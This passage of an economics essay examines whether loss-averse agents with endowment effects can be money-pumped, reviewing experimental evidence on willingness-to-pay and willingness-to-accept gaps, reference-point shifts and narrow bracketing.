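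The upfront pump fails against Munro and Sugden's agent because it works only on preferences that are circular from a single holding. The agent keeps its original bundle, x, until it accepts an offer, so it judges every offer from x. Judged from x, it ranks y above x and x above z, which is not circular. If the trader asks for a fee to let it keep x, with offers of y and then z to follow, the agent refuses to pay and takes y. The earlier pump also fails if the agent knows there will be three offers, because it turns down y twice and accepts it the third time, when no further trade can follow.

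No other fixed series of offers would make this agent pay to end up with x. At the last offer it can refuse and keep x, so it ends with something it ranks at least as high as x. At the offer before that, it can refuse and wait for the last one, so it accepts only if accepting leads to something at least as good. The same reasoning applies to every earlier offer. The dean's candidate is not protected in this way, because her ranking is circular even while she holds A.

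This argument assumes that the outcomes involve no chance, that the agent correctly predicts its own later choices, and that refusing an offer does not change its reference point. The agent must also know the whole series of offers in advance. If the trader offers only y, then returns unannounced with z, and later with x for a fee, the agent will accept each time and complete the cycle. This would not show that the agent was irrational by Gustafsson's definition in *Money-Pump Arguments*, which requires foreknowledge, but the agent would still have lost the fee.

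## How wide is the no-trade band in experiments, and when does it disappear?

An endowment effect protects an agent only if the agent's selling price for the goods on offer is higher than its buying price. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, measured both prices in a series of classroom markets. Much of the later debate about the gap is over how to interpret their results.

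### The mug and token markets

In the first experiment, 44 students in a law and economics class at Cornell University traded tokens, then coffee mugs, then pens. The tokens served as a control. The experimenters gave half the students a token and told each student how much cash a token was worth to them, an amount that varied across the class. Owners marked whether they would sell at each price on a list, and the other students marked whether they would buy. The experimenters then found the price at which the number of willing sellers matched the number of willing buyers.

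After three token markets, students in alternate seats each received a mug that the bookstore sold for $6, and the class held four mug markets under the same rules. Afterwards, the experimenters picked one of the four at random and carried out its trades. They then gave pens with a $3.98 price tag to the students who had been buyers in the mug markets, and the class held four pen markets.

Because the mugs went to half the class regardless of taste, about half of the 22 students who liked mugs most should have started without one. If ownership didn't affect value, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands.

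| Good | Trades predicted in each market | Trades made | Median selling price | Median buying price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 11 | 12, 11, 10 | Same as buying price | Same as selling price |
| Mugs | 11 | 4, 1, 2, 2 | $5.25 | $2.25 to $2.75 |
| Pens | 11 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | $1.75 to $2.50 | $0.75 |

Trading in the token markets almost exactly matched textbook predictions, so neither confusion about the rules nor the effort of trading can explain why so few mugs changed hands. Across four experiments, students made 91 percent of the predicted token trades but only 31 percent of the predicted trades in goods. In a fifth experiment, the experimenters drew the price at random so that nobody could gain by misstating a value. The median selling price for a mug was still $5.75, while the median buying price was $2.25.

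Kahneman and colleagues saw no sign that practice closed the gap between selling and buying prices. This holds for most of their markets, but in one experiment with about 74 students, the ratio of selling to buying prices fell from 3.8 in the first mug market to 1.8 in the fifth.

Two further experiments added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the cash. Sellers also chose between leaving with a mug and leaving with the cash. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers in one experiment, and $7.00, $3.50 and $2.00 in the other. If a chooser's price is the base value, λ for a mug was about 2.3 in the first experiment and 2 in the second, while λ for money was about 1.1 and 1.75. So the agent's reluctance to give up the good is the main barrier to a pump, and the agent may resist a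 cash fee much less.

The experimenters also let 35 pairs of students bargain face to face. One student in each pair had a ticket worth $3 to them and $5 to their partner, and 29 pairs agreed on a sale. When the partner then had a chocolate bar to sell, only 7 pairs agreed, although 17 or 18 sales were expected because ownership was random. The Coase theorem holds that if bargaining is costless, who owns a thing first should not affect who ends up with it. *Experimenting with the Coase theorem* lists four possible explanations of the 1990 findings, of which only the endowment effect conflicts with the theorem.

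### How the gap varies between goods

In a 2002 review by Horowitz and McConnell, selling prices for ordinary market goods were nearly three times buying prices, according to Weaver and Frederick's *A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect*. A later meta-analysis by Tunçel and Hammitt, cited in *Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services* (2020), found an average ratio of 3.28 across all goods and 6.23 for environmental ones. The 2020 paper, also a meta-analysis, found ratios above 1 for healthcare, but smaller than those in earlier meta-analyses. Its ratios depended considerably on how it treated people who answered zero, since no finite ratio exists for someone who would pay nothing.

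Horowitz and McConnell found that the ratio of selling price to buying price rises as goods become less ordinary. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* discusses one explanation, that the effort of learning what an unfamiliar good is worth drives the two prices apart. For public goods, Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people may think it illegitimate for anyone to buy their consent to a loss such as dirtier air, and so demand an enormous sum. At the other extreme is money. Nobody should pay more than $10 for a $10 note or sell one for less, so the two prices should be identical, although *Value and Outcome Uncertainty* notes that nobody had tested this.

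These ratios need care when applied to a money pump, because a pump involves one person who both buys and sells. In the mug markets, each student gave either a buying price or a selling price, so any one student's no-trade band has to be inferred from two groups. *Effects of Study Design Characteristics on the WTA–WTP Disparity* (2005) combined many studies and found a smaller gap when the same people gave both prices, and when researchers used repeated bids instead of a single question. Both conditions would hold in a pump. But the gap was larger when people paid out of their own pockets than when they paid indirectly, such as through taxes, and a pump takes money directly.

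### Does the gap come from the procedure?

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler have argued that the gap between selling and buying prices comes from how researchers run their experiments, not from people's preferences. Ericson and Fuster (2013) review the dispute in *The Endowment Effect*. In their 2005 study, Plott and Zeiler suspected that people misunderstood the pricing method, in which a random price decides whether a trade happens, and fell back on the habit of buying low and selling high. So they kept participants anonymous and gave them paid practice with lottery tickets before asking them to price a mug. In the pooled data from 74 people, buying prices were slightly but not significantly higher than selling prices.

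In 2007, Plott and Zeiler studied swaps like Knetsch's between mugs and chocolate. People might refuse to swap because they assume the item they received is the better one, or because they feel rude handing back a gift. Plott and Zeiler made it clear that chance had decided who got which item, stopped stressing ownership, and let people choose on a form instead of by a show of hands. The reluctance to swap mostly or completely disappeared.

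In one version, people had the other item in front of them while they chose, and they swapped slightly more often than a single ranking would predict (p = 0.06). This evidence is too weak to rely on, but people who reliably wanted whichever item they did not own would be vulnerable to the two-step pump, from mug to chocolate and back.

Several researchers tried to bring the gap back. Isoni and colleagues randomly assigned people to Plott and Zeiler's procedure or the 1990 one, and paid everyone the same fee for turning up. Neither procedure produced a significant gap for goods. They suspected the fee was responsible, because people spend money more freely when an experimenter has just given it to them, but Plott and Zeiler doubted this explanation. Koh and Wong found a significant gap after removing the practice round. Knetsch and Wong found a moderate reluctance to swap when they worded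 the form to make a swap feel more like a loss, and a much larger reluctance when people held an item they had been told they did not yet own.

Ericson and Fuster still regard loss aversion as the leading explanation, but they accept that ownership alone probably did not produce the striking early results. They add that most legal applications of the endowment effect don't require it to appear within minutes, since people usually own things for much longer. That reply is less helpful against a money pump, because a trader who cycles goods quickly gives the agent only a short time with each one. The agent's protection then has to come from the immediate effect, which is disputed.

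### Experienced traders

John List offered people swaps between collectibles at shows where collectors trade sports cards and pins. Inexperienced collectors were as reluctant to swap as students in the laboratory, but the most experienced traders and dealers showed no reluctance. He found the same pattern with mugs and chocolate bars, so the dealers' willingness to swap apparently extended to goods outside their trade.

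People who dislike giving things up may avoid becoming dealers. To test this, List recruited 60 people in the sports-card market and paid half of them to trade more over six months. The share of the paid group who accepted his swap rose from 10 percent to over 50 percent, while in the other group it stayed below 25 percent. List acknowledges that the people he paid may have guessed what he wanted to see. Ericson and Fuster add that few people get much practice selling their belongings, and that even the less active card traders had an endowment effect.

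Engelmann and Hollard produced a similar change much faster. They made people trade their item or lose it in three preliminary rounds, after which those people were no longer reluctant to swap. They argue that people avoid trades because they are unsure how trading will go, and that forced practice removes this worry. Ericson and Fuster object that this does not explain why the endowment effect is smaller when the two items are similar.

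None of these experiments shows whether experienced traders can avoid money pumps without the reluctance to trade that they have lost. If half the people start with each item and ownership makes no difference, half of them should swap. But half would also swap if everyone decided by tossing a coin. A swap rate near 50 percent is therefore no evidence that a dealer's preferences over a larger set of goods are free of cycles. If they did contain a cycle, he would no longer be reluctant to trade around it.

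### Bad deals and inertia

Weaver and Frederick think the gap between selling and buying prices comes mostly from people wanting to avoid a bad deal, and little from the pain of losing a possession. In their model, a person values a good at v and has a reference price r in mind, usually the market price. If r is above v, selling at v feels like a bad deal, so the person asks for more. If r is below v, buying at v feels like a bad deal, so the person offers less. Most people value a product such as a mug at less than its shop price, which would explain why the gap usually comes from sellers asking for more than v rather than buyers offering less.

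They tested this by varying the price people saw. In one study, they told 125 people the price of a box of candy at either a cinema or a discount store. In another, they put one of two price stickers on a mechanical pencil.

| Good | Price shown | Average selling price | Average buying price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy | $4.00 | $2.88 | $1.54 |
| Candy | $1.49 | $1.58 | $1.20 |
| Pencil | $2.29 | $1.51 | $0.68 |
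| Pencil | $0.79 | $0.82 | $0.92 |

At the lower prices, neither gap was statistically significant. A third study used a ticket with a one-in-three chance of winning $2.50. When the instructions said the ticket would probably be worth nothing, buyers offered less, so selling prices were about twice buying prices. When the instructions mentioned the $2.50 prize, sellers asked for more, so selling prices were again nearly twice buying prices. When the instructions gave the average winnings of 83 cents, the gap was negligible.

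Reference prices don't explain Knetsch's swaps as well. If a mug has a higher market price than a bar of chocolate, trading the mug for the chocolate is a bad deal and the reverse trade is a good one, yet mug owners and chocolate owners both kept what they had. Weaver and Frederick don't entirely reject loss aversion, since a bad deal in their model is a loss measured from a price. Ericson and Fuster count reference prices among several reference points that probably matter, along with ownership and expectations.

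Gal rejects loss aversion and explains the gap between buying and selling prices by inertia. On his account, the two prices mark roughly the ends of the range in which a person has no clear preference. The main reply is Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes's finding that the gap survives when people may give a range of prices. The mug experiments also raise a difficulty. The choosers owned neither the mug nor the cash, so inertia should put their prices near the middle of the range. In both experiments their median was closer to the buyers' than to the sellers', as one would expect if giving up a mug hurts more than giving up cash.

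Inertia kept most of Gal's students from swapping one quarter for another, but it would give them little protection against a trader. Both coins are clearly worth 25 cents, so by Gal's reasoning an extra penny should be enough to make people swap. A money pump works only if the agent prefers each new good enough to pay for it, but inertia can block a trade only when the agent has no clear preference for the new good.

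### People with no band

Averages also hide people who prefer the object they were not given. Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, gave each of 1,024 people one of two objects and asked which they would choose, and how much they wanted and liked each one. Most favoured the object they had received, but about a quarter favoured the other object on all three questions. From this, the researchers estimated that 38 percent of people have a λ below 1, which they call gain-loving. They also cite a review of eight earlier studies, nearly all of which used choices between lotteries, where an average of 22 percent of people were gain-loving.

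Someone who favours the other object may just like it better. To separate the two explanations, Goette and colleagues gave people a new pair of objects and offered a real swap. Those whose earlier answers suggested loss aversion tended to keep the new object, while those with an estimated λ below 1 were more willing to exchange it. Taste for the first pair could not predict choices about the second. The average person was still loss averse, since only 38 percent of those offered an ordinary swap accepted it, compared with the half expected without an endowment effect.

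A person with λ below 1 has a negative no-trade band. Suppose a mug and a chocolate bar both have a base value of 6, and λ is 0.8 for goods and money alike. Swapping either for the other brings a gain of 6 and a loss of 4.8, so the person will pay a fee of up to 1.50. Swapping back looks just as good, so a trader could collect almost 3 on each round trip. Nobody in the experiment had a chance to swap back, so whether gain-loving people would do it is unknown. They might feel differently about an object they had just chosen to give away.

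### The goods a trader would choose

A trader running a money pump would do better with goods other than mugs. Kahneman and colleagues expect no endowment effect for goods held for resale, or for goods whose owner can easily buy a perfect substitute for less than the selling price. A shopkeeper, for example, doesn't feel that he has lost the shoes he sells. In their 1991 article they add that buyers don't treat ordinary spending as a loss either, unless the price seems unusually high. They allow for some reluctance to resell at a loss, and note that sales of houses and shares fall when prices drop.

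The absence of a no-trade band for tokens doesn't expose traders to a money pump, because tokens have fixed cash values, which rule out a pump even without loss aversion. The same is true for a dealer who values his goods at the prices he expects them to fetch, as long as his estimates don't change between trades. He may lose money by misjudging a price, but his preferences can't form a cycle because he ranks goods by their value in money.

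Lottery tickets also pay out in cash, but the argument fails for them because people have to judge for themselves what a chance of winning is worth. Weaver and Frederick were able to change the prices of a ticket with a single sentence. Isoni and colleagues found a clear gap for lotteries in their own data and in Plott and Zeiler's practice rounds, and in their own experiment it did not shrink with repetition. Plott and Zeiler replied that these prices reflect irrational choices, mistaken beliefs about the odds and attitudes to risk that changed from round to round. If they are right, people value lotteries inconsistently enough to need protection from money pumps, but the gap does not reliably provide it.

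*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found diminishing sensitivity to outcomes on average, though the estimates varied systematically with how researchers measured them. In trades between goods, diminishing sensitivity to losses is what makes a losing cycle possible for a loss-averse agent, so this newest evidence on gambles doesn't make them look any safer from money pumps.

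*Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated than You Think* (Dean, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2017) reports a representative survey of 3,000 American adults who answered for real money. Their buying and selling prices for a lottery ticket were at best slightly correlated, so those who would pay more for the ticket did not generally ask more for it. The average gap between the two prices is therefore a poor guide to any one person's gap. Suppose buying prices are spread evenly from $1 to $5, selling prices are spread evenly from $2 to $6, and the two are unrelated. The average selling price is $1 higher, yet about 28 percent of people would pay more for the ticket than they would accept for it.

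Some of this mismatch is probably momentary error, but a trader could profit from errors too. He could offer to sell the ticket at a high price and buy it back at a low one, then wait for the agent to make a mistake in each direction.

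## What happens when someone else can change the reference point?

The agent refuses bad trades because it measures gains and losses relative to what it holds, so a trader could try to change that reference point rather than wait for the agent to make a mistake. Shops do something similar when they let customers take a product home before paying for it.

### Prices from three reference points

In the earlier invented example, a mug has a base value of 6 and λ is 2 for both mugs and money. The agent scores trading and not trading against its reference point and picks whichever scores higher. When its reference point is its current holdings, it buys below 3 and sells above 12. Its prices from other reference points are calculated with the same rule, not taken from any published study.

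Suppose the trader changes only the agent's sense of whether it owns the mug. A non-owner that already counts the mug as its own treats not buying as losing the mug, which scores −12. If it buys, it loses only the price p, which scores −2p, so it buys at any price below 6. An owner that doesn't yet count the mug as its own chooses between gaining the mug, worth 6, and gaining p, so it sells at any price above 6.

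Finally, suppose the agent judges the offer as if the trade had already happened. A would-be buyer counts the mug as its own and the price p as spent. Buying scores 0, and refusing scores p − 12 because the buyer loses the mug and gains p, so it buys at any price below 12. An owner counts the mug as gone and the money as received. Selling scores 0 and keeping the mug scores 6 − 2 × p, so it sells at any price above 3.

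| Reference point | Buys below | Sells above | Trader's best result per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current holdings | 3 | 12 | Loses 9 |
| Only the mug's ownership reset | 6 | 6 | Breaks even |
| Proposed trade already made | 12 | 3 | Gains 9 |

In the last case, the agent has the same prices as the earlier agent that gave gains double weight, and the trader can take almost 9 a round. If the base value is v, his profit approaches (λ − 1/λ) × v, the same amount he would lose if the agent judged from its current holdings. A heavier weight on losses, which protected the agent before, now raises the trader's profit, from 5 with λ at 1.5 to 16 with λ at 3. An agent with λ at 1 would have both prices at 6 from any reference point. For an agent with λ below 1, the same shift in reference point would block a pump that otherwise works.

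Koszegi and Rabin (2004), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, take the reference point to be what a person recently expected to happen. They prove that if a person would leave her reference point for another riskless outcome, she would also choose that outcome when it is her reference point. Moving the reference point to a proposed trade can therefore turn a refusal into an acceptance, but never the reverse. Koszegi and Rabin note that their theory violates the no-cycling conditions proposed by Sagi and by Masatlioglu and Ok, but they do not find those conditions compelling as standards of rationality.

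### Why the trader has to do it twice

If the trader moves the reference point only when he sells the mug, or only when he buys it back, he gains nothing from moving it. The table below gives his best result per round for each combination.

| | Agent sells above 12 (current holdings) | Agent sells above 6 (ownership reset) | Agent sells above 3 (trade already made) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent buys below 3 (current holdings) | −9 | −3 | 0 |
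| Agent buys below 6 (ownership reset) | −6 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent buys below 12 (trade already made) | 0 | 6 | 9 |

If a trader persuades an agent that doesn't own a mug to judge the purchase as if it had already happened, the agent will pay at most what an owner would ask. But once the agent owns the mug and judges from its holdings, the trader must pay that asking price to get the mug back.

Resetting ownership alone is harmless only if the agent weights losses of mugs and money equally. If it minds losing a mug more than losing cash, a non-owner that thinks of the mug as its own will pay more than 6 for it. In one of the mug experiments by Kahneman and colleagues, the chooser prices implied a λ of about 2.3 for mugs and 1.1 for money. An agent with those weights would pay up to 6 × 2.3 / 1.1, or about 12.50, and sell for anything above 6. The trader could then make about 6.50 a round without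 changing the agent's reference point for money.

### Equivalent gains

The middle case can be tested using what economists call an equivalent gain, the smallest sum that someone without a good would choose over receiving it free. The choosers in the mug experiments named this sum. It should be close to the base value, and an owner that did not yet count the mug as its own would sell at the same price.

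The equivalent gain is one of several such measures. In *A Test of the Theory of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Bateman, Munro and colleagues (1997) identified eight ways to measure how people trade money against a good. The methods differ in the reference point and in whether people answer in money or in units of the good. Buying and selling prices are two of the eight, and loss aversion predicts systematic differences across the full set.

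If people are loss averse about both goods and money, the equivalent gain should lie between the buying price and the selling price. *What Can I Get For It?* (Lunn and Lunn, 2014) gathered data from earlier experiments, five of which measured all three. These are the average values.

| Good | Buying price | Equivalent gain | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate vouchers | £1.52 | £2.85 | £3.09 |
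| Mug | $2.82 | $3.31 | $7.51 |
| Pen | $1.44 | $2.50 | $4.22 |
| Pen (later experiment) | $3.60 | $3.19 | $3.29 |
| Chocolate | $4.51 | $6.24 | $11.24 |

The equivalent gain lies between the buying and selling prices in four of the five cases. Where it falls between them matters to a trader who can affect only the sense of ownership. For the mug it is close to the buying price, which suggests that people minded losing the mug much more than losing money. If the averages described one person, she would pay about $6.40 for a mug she already thought of as hers and sell a mug she did not yet think of as hers for $3.31. The pattern is reversed for the vouchers. The same person would pay only about £1.65 for them and want £2.85 to sell, so the trader would still lose money.

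Lunn and Lunn themselves doubt that loss aversion produces these gaps. They matched the ranked valuations of different groups and found that sellers in the lowest fifth asked 1.97 times the equivalent gain, while those in the highest fifth asked 1.25 times. Constant loss aversion predicts the same ratio at every level. They think people set prices partly by what they expect others to pay or accept, as they would in a market where they could wait for a better offer. Someone who values a mug at little can still hope to find a buyer who values it more.

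Lunn and Lunn acknowledge that they tested this explanation only indirectly. But if it is right, making someone feel that a mug is hers would not be enough to produce the prices in the invented example. The trader would have to mislead her about the market.

### Trials and refunds

A trader can also move the reference point without persuading anyone, by handing over the good first and asking for the decision later.

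With a free trial, the agent has the mug before it pays. Once its reference point includes the mug, returning it would be a loss of 12, so the agent will pay up to 6 to keep it instead of 3. A sale with a full refund can leave the agent paying even more. For example, the agent might pay 11 and have a month to return the mug. Once it is used to having the mug and 11 less in cash, returning the mug would bring a gain of 11 and a loss of 12, so it keeps the mug.

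The agent would never have agreed to pay 11 to keep the mug. But if it expects its present preferences to last, it expects to return the mug and sees the purchase as a free loan. The trader can then do the same thing in reverse by offering 4 for the mug, with a month to cancel. The agent accepts, expecting to cancel, perhaps to have the use of the cash in the meantime. Once it has adjusted to having the 4 and no mug, cancelling would mean a gain of 6 from the mug and a loss of 8 from giving up the cash, so it lets the sale stand. It now has no mug and is 7 poorer, although it judged every decision relative to what it held at the time.

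This does not contradict the proof that constant loss aversion rules out a pump, because that proof assumes the agent treats each trade as final when accepting it. Here the agent accepts the trade thinking it can undo it for free, and decides whether to do so only after its reference point has moved. An agent that foresaw the change would refuse both offers. Whether the scheme works on people therefore depends on how quickly they get used to having or lacking a thing, and on whether they foresee this.

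### How quickly ownership changes value

Strahilevitz and Loewenstein (1998) report four studies in *The Effect of Ownership History on the Valuation of Objects*. They found that people value an object more the longer they have owned it. Koszegi and Rabin mention that in one of the studies, the selling price of a mug kept rising over periods of up to 20 minutes.

Strahilevitz and Loewenstein also found that owners came to see their objects as more attractive over time, though not immediately. So the object's base value may rise along with the extra weight owners put on losing it. The longer someone owns the mug, the more a trader has to pay to buy it back.

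People also stay attached to objects they have lost. Former owners valued an object more than people who had never had it, and the difference appeared to grow with how long they had owned it. This attachment might help a trader sell the same mug to the same person a second time. But in the refund scheme it makes the second trade harder, because a seller who still partly thinks of the mug as hers is more likely to cancel the sale. These findings suggest that it is easier to get people used to having something than to being without it.

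People can start to feel that something is theirs before they own it. In the experiments in *Power of Touch*, the longer people examined an object they did not own, the more they valued it. *Power of Touch* attributes this to a feeling of ownership and suggests that the same feeling, not ownership itself, explains Strahilevitz and Loewenstein's results.

Live Science's *Study: You Touch It, You Buy It* reports the bids from that research. People held an inexpensive mug for 10 or 30 seconds, heard its retail price and then bid for it in either an open auction, where they could see other bids, or a closed one.

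| Auction | Stated retail price | Average bid after 10 seconds | Average bid after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | $4.95 | $2.44 | $3.91 |
| Closed | $3.95 | $2.24 | $3.07 |

Handling the item for 20 more seconds raised the average bid by about 60 percent in the open auction and 37 percent in the closed one. In the invented example, a complete reset of ownership doubles the buying price from 3 to 6. Handling therefore produced a large part of the increase assumed in the example, though the average bid stayed below the retail price even after 30 seconds.

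An open auction could add to the feeling of ownership. The highest bidder may begin to think of the item as hers, so if a rival outbids her, she would be giving it up rather than failing to get it. Loss aversion then predicts that she will bid beyond the limit she set at the start. Handling had a bigger effect in the open auction, which fits this idea, but the evidence is weak because the two auctions also differed in the stated retail price. A competitive bidder might also exceed her limit just to win.

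### Do people see the change coming?

Loewenstein and Adler (1995), in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, tested whether people know they will become attached to what they receive. They showed students a mug with their university's logo and asked some of them to imagine owning it and mark whether they would keep it or trade it for each of 40 sums from 25 cents to $10. Every student then received a real mug and filled in a similar form that determined whether they kept it or traded it.

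| Group | Predicted selling price | Actual selling price |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon undergraduates | $3.73 | $5.40 |
| Adults in University of Pittsburgh evening classes | $3.27 | $4.56 |

Students who had made no prediction asked for somewhat more, $6.46 at Carnegie Mellon and $4.98 at Pittsburgh. Making a low prediction first may have kept the other students' actual asking prices down.

The students had no reason to predict carefully, so Loewenstein and Adler ran a second experiment with 106 people in executive classes at Northwestern University. Some of them could win a mug on a coin flip. Before the flip, they had to name a binding selling price in case they won. They asked for $4.16 on average. People who already had a mug asked for $5.96, and people choosing between a mug and cash switched to the cash at $4.05.

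People waiting for the coin flip priced the mug almost as if they would never become attached to it. On a scale where 0 is perfect foresight and 1 is no foresight, Loewenstein and Adler put the error at 0.94. Of the 34 people who won a mug, 17 then wanted to raise their price and only 3 wanted to lower it.

This is the closest these experiments come to the selling side of the middle case. A trader who got people to agree to a buy-back price before handing over the mug would pay about $1.80 less than if he waited. But to make a profit he would still have to sell the mug for more than $4.16, and in most experiments buyers offer less than choosers do, so he would also have to raise the price buyers are willing to pay.

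Loewenstein and Adler suggest two reasons why people don't learn to expect that they will become attached to what they own. People seldom have to give something up soon after getting it, so they rarely notice how attached they have become. They may also forget how little they wanted it before. A money pump would remove the first obstacle because it takes each good away soon after supplying it, so someone who went through the cycle twice would get more practice at noticing their attachment than ordinary life offers.

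The trader might make the same mistake. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, found in five studies that owners and buyers both overestimate how similar the other side's valuation is to their own. This error can lower people's earnings in a market, and it arises partly because they mispredict what they would feel in the other role. A trader without a mug would therefore tend to offer too little to get one back.

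### Changing what people expect

If expectations set the reference point, as Koszegi and Rabin propose, a trader might be able to change it without handing anything over. In their example, if a shopper expects to buy a pair of shoes, going home without them feels like a loss, which inclines her to buy. If she expects not to buy, parting with the money feels like the loss. At some prices, she would therefore do whichever she expected to do.

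In the invented example, this happens at any price between 3 and 12. The trader would want the agent to expect to buy the mug at 11 and, once it has the mug, to expect to sell it at 4. He must hide the second trade until the first is done. If the agent expected both trades, its reference point would already include being 7 poorer with no mug, so refusing to start would feel like a gain of 7. An agent would also be safe if it compared the plans it could carry out and adopted the best one, because it would plan to buy only below the base value and sell only above it.

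Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, tested whether expectations affect the reference point. They gave people an item and randomly varied the chance of being allowed to trade it. People with a smaller chance were more likely to choose to keep the item. This suggests that the reference point depends partly on what people expect to end up with, and that a trader could make people more willing to swap by making a swap seem likely.

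Other attempts have had less success. Kőszegi and Rabin describe an unpublished experiment by Ariely and Kőszegi in which half of an undergraduate class at MIT had a 90 percent chance of receiving a mug and the other half a 10 percent chance. The two groups' selling prices differed in the direction the theory predicts, but not significantly.

*Randomizing Endowments* (Cerulli-Harms, Goette and Sprenger, 2019) used a stronger method, forced exchange, in which people might have to give up their item whatever they chose. As the chance of this grows, people can no longer expect to keep what they have, and in theory the endowment effect could disappear or even reverse. A trader would need a reversal, since people would then favour whichever item they did not have. But the experiments, with 930 people, gave only tentative support for the theory.

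Fehr and Kübler (2022), in *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, ran the largest of these tests as part of an annual survey of German households. Interviewers visited people at home, gave each household either a microfibre towel or a notebook with a pen, each worth about five euros, and offered a swap at the end of the interview. They told about half the people about the swap when they handed over the item, and the rest only when they offered it.

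| | Swapped the item |
|---|---|
| Started with the towel | 38% |
| Started with the notebook | 28% |
| Knew about the swap from the start | 32.4% |
| Learned of it at the end | 32.7% |

In a separate group who could choose freely, 58 percent took the notebook, so tastes were fairly evenly divided. About a third of the roughly 2,800 people offered a swap accepted, compared with the half expected without an endowment effect. Advance notice made no difference, and the estimate was precise enough to make an increase in acceptance of more than about three percentage points unlikely.

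According to Koszegi and Rabin's theory, people who knew they could swap should have done so whenever they preferred the other item. Fehr and Kübler think most people expected to keep the item as soon as they received it, whether or not they knew about the swap. Those who wanted the other item seem to have decided almost as quickly. According to the interviewers, about 23 percent immediately asked to swap, and 73 percent of those who asked swapped when they got the chance.

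People can know that they may swap without expecting to, so the result doesn't rule out stronger methods. Expectations might also push people in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. Fehr and Kübler cite an experiment by Campos-Mercade and colleagues in which loss-averse people became more willing to swap when trade became more likely, and gain-loving people became less willing. But Fehr and Kübler found no sign of such a split among the German households, so a trader who merely mentioned that a swap was possible would probably achieve nothing.

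The household results also cast doubt on whether loss aversion governs these choices at all. Fehr and Kübler measured people's loss aversion using hypothetical gambles with money and found almost no correlation (0.01) with whether they swapped. Perhaps nearly everyone was loss averse, so the measure could not separate them, or perhaps loss aversion about money at risk differs from loss aversion about goods. If neither is true, λ may not be what keeps people from swapping, and a trader could not count on it to set his profit.

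Money worries may have changed people's choices more than expectations did. People were 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to swap in the two weeks before payday than in the week after. Fehr and Kübler call this evidence suggestive. A trader who could choose when to offer a swap might gain more from the timing than from trying to change people's expectations.

### Both halves in the same person

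None of these experiments took the same people through a full cycle of buying high and selling low. Handling a mug made people bid more for it, but nobody then tried to buy it back cheaply. Loewenstein and Adler got people to name low selling prices in advance, but those people had not paid for their mugs. *Randomizing Endowments* came closest to reversing the reluctance to trade, but its results were only tentative.

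The separate effects are large enough to make a pump conceivable. In Lunn and Lunn's data, the average buying price for a mug was $2.82 and the average equivalent gain was $3.31. If extra handling raised the buying price by 60 percent, as in the open auction, people would pay about $4.51. If they had agreed beforehand to sell at the equivalent gain, the trader would make about $1.20 a round. With the 37 percent increase from the closed auction, he would make about 55 cents. These estimates combine averages from different people and different mugs, and they treat the whole increase from extra handling as a change in the reference point.

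The two methods would also be hard to use together. The trader has to fix the buy-back price before the person becomes attached to the mug, so she would have agreed to sell at $3.31 shortly before he asked her to pay $4.51. She could see from the two prices alone that she would lose $1.20. If he waits until she has forgotten the first price, or doesn't mention buying the mug back until she owns it, he has to deal with her attachment to it, which grows the longer she has it.

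## Does repackaging or redescribing the offers make the agent exploitable?

A trader can change how he presents his offers without changing the agent's reference point. He can split one decision into two, sell many things for a single payment, or describe the same gamble in different words. None of this would matter to an agent that added up the effects of all its choices before making any of them, but most people don't do that.

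### Two reasonable choices that add up to a bad one

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave 150 students two decisions and asked them to look at both before answering.

| Decision | Option | Chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: a sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| First | B: a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 | 16% |
| Second | C: a sure loss of $750 | 13% |
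| Second | D: a 75% chance of losing $1,000 | 87% |

Most students (73 percent) chose A and D, and only 3 percent chose B and C. But A and D together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. B and C together give the same odds of winning $250 or losing $750, so each outcome is $10 better. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combinations to another 86 students, all of them chose B and C. In a version with much smaller stakes, in which one participant in ten played for real money, 60 percent still chose the worse pair.

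The students were bracketing narrowly, which means making each choice separately even though the outcomes add up. Loss aversion could not help them because the first decision involves only gains and the second only losses, and the loss-aversion parameter λ has no effect on either.

A trader could profit from this mistake without a cycle. Suppose someone has a lottery ticket with a 25 percent chance of paying $1,000, and also a bill for $750. The trader offers her $240 for the ticket. Separately, he offers to pay the bill if she agrees to give him $1,000 should the ticket lose. If she accepts both offers, she will end up $240 ahead or $760 behind, instead of $250 ahead or $750 behind. She is $10 worse off whether or not the ticket wins, and the trader makes $10 without risk.

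She could know about both offers in advance and still accept them, so the trader doesn't need to surprise her, as some of the earlier schemes did. But she must judge each offer as the students did, from a starting point of no ticket and no bill. If she counts the ticket as hers, selling it means losing a chance of $1,000, and with λ at 2 she will want more than $240. Similarly, if she already expects to pay the bill, she will refuse to exchange it for a gamble that could cost her more. The students had no current option to keep, so an endowment effect could not protect them.

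### Who can make this mistake?

*Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) proves that nearly anyone who brackets narrowly can end up with a combination like A and D. The proof uses the risk premium, which is a gamble's average payout minus the sure sum that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble.

1. Take any gamble, and make a second version by raising every prize by the same amount. Suppose the person's risk premium is higher for the raised version.
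2. Let her choose between the raised version and a sure sum slightly above what it is worth to her. She takes the sure sum.
3. Let her choose between the original gamble and a sure sum slightly below what that is worth to her. She takes the gamble.
4. If she had made the opposite choices, she would have faced the same risk with more money. The difference is almost as large as the gap between her two risk premiums.

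If her risk premium is higher for the original gamble, the two versions swap roles.

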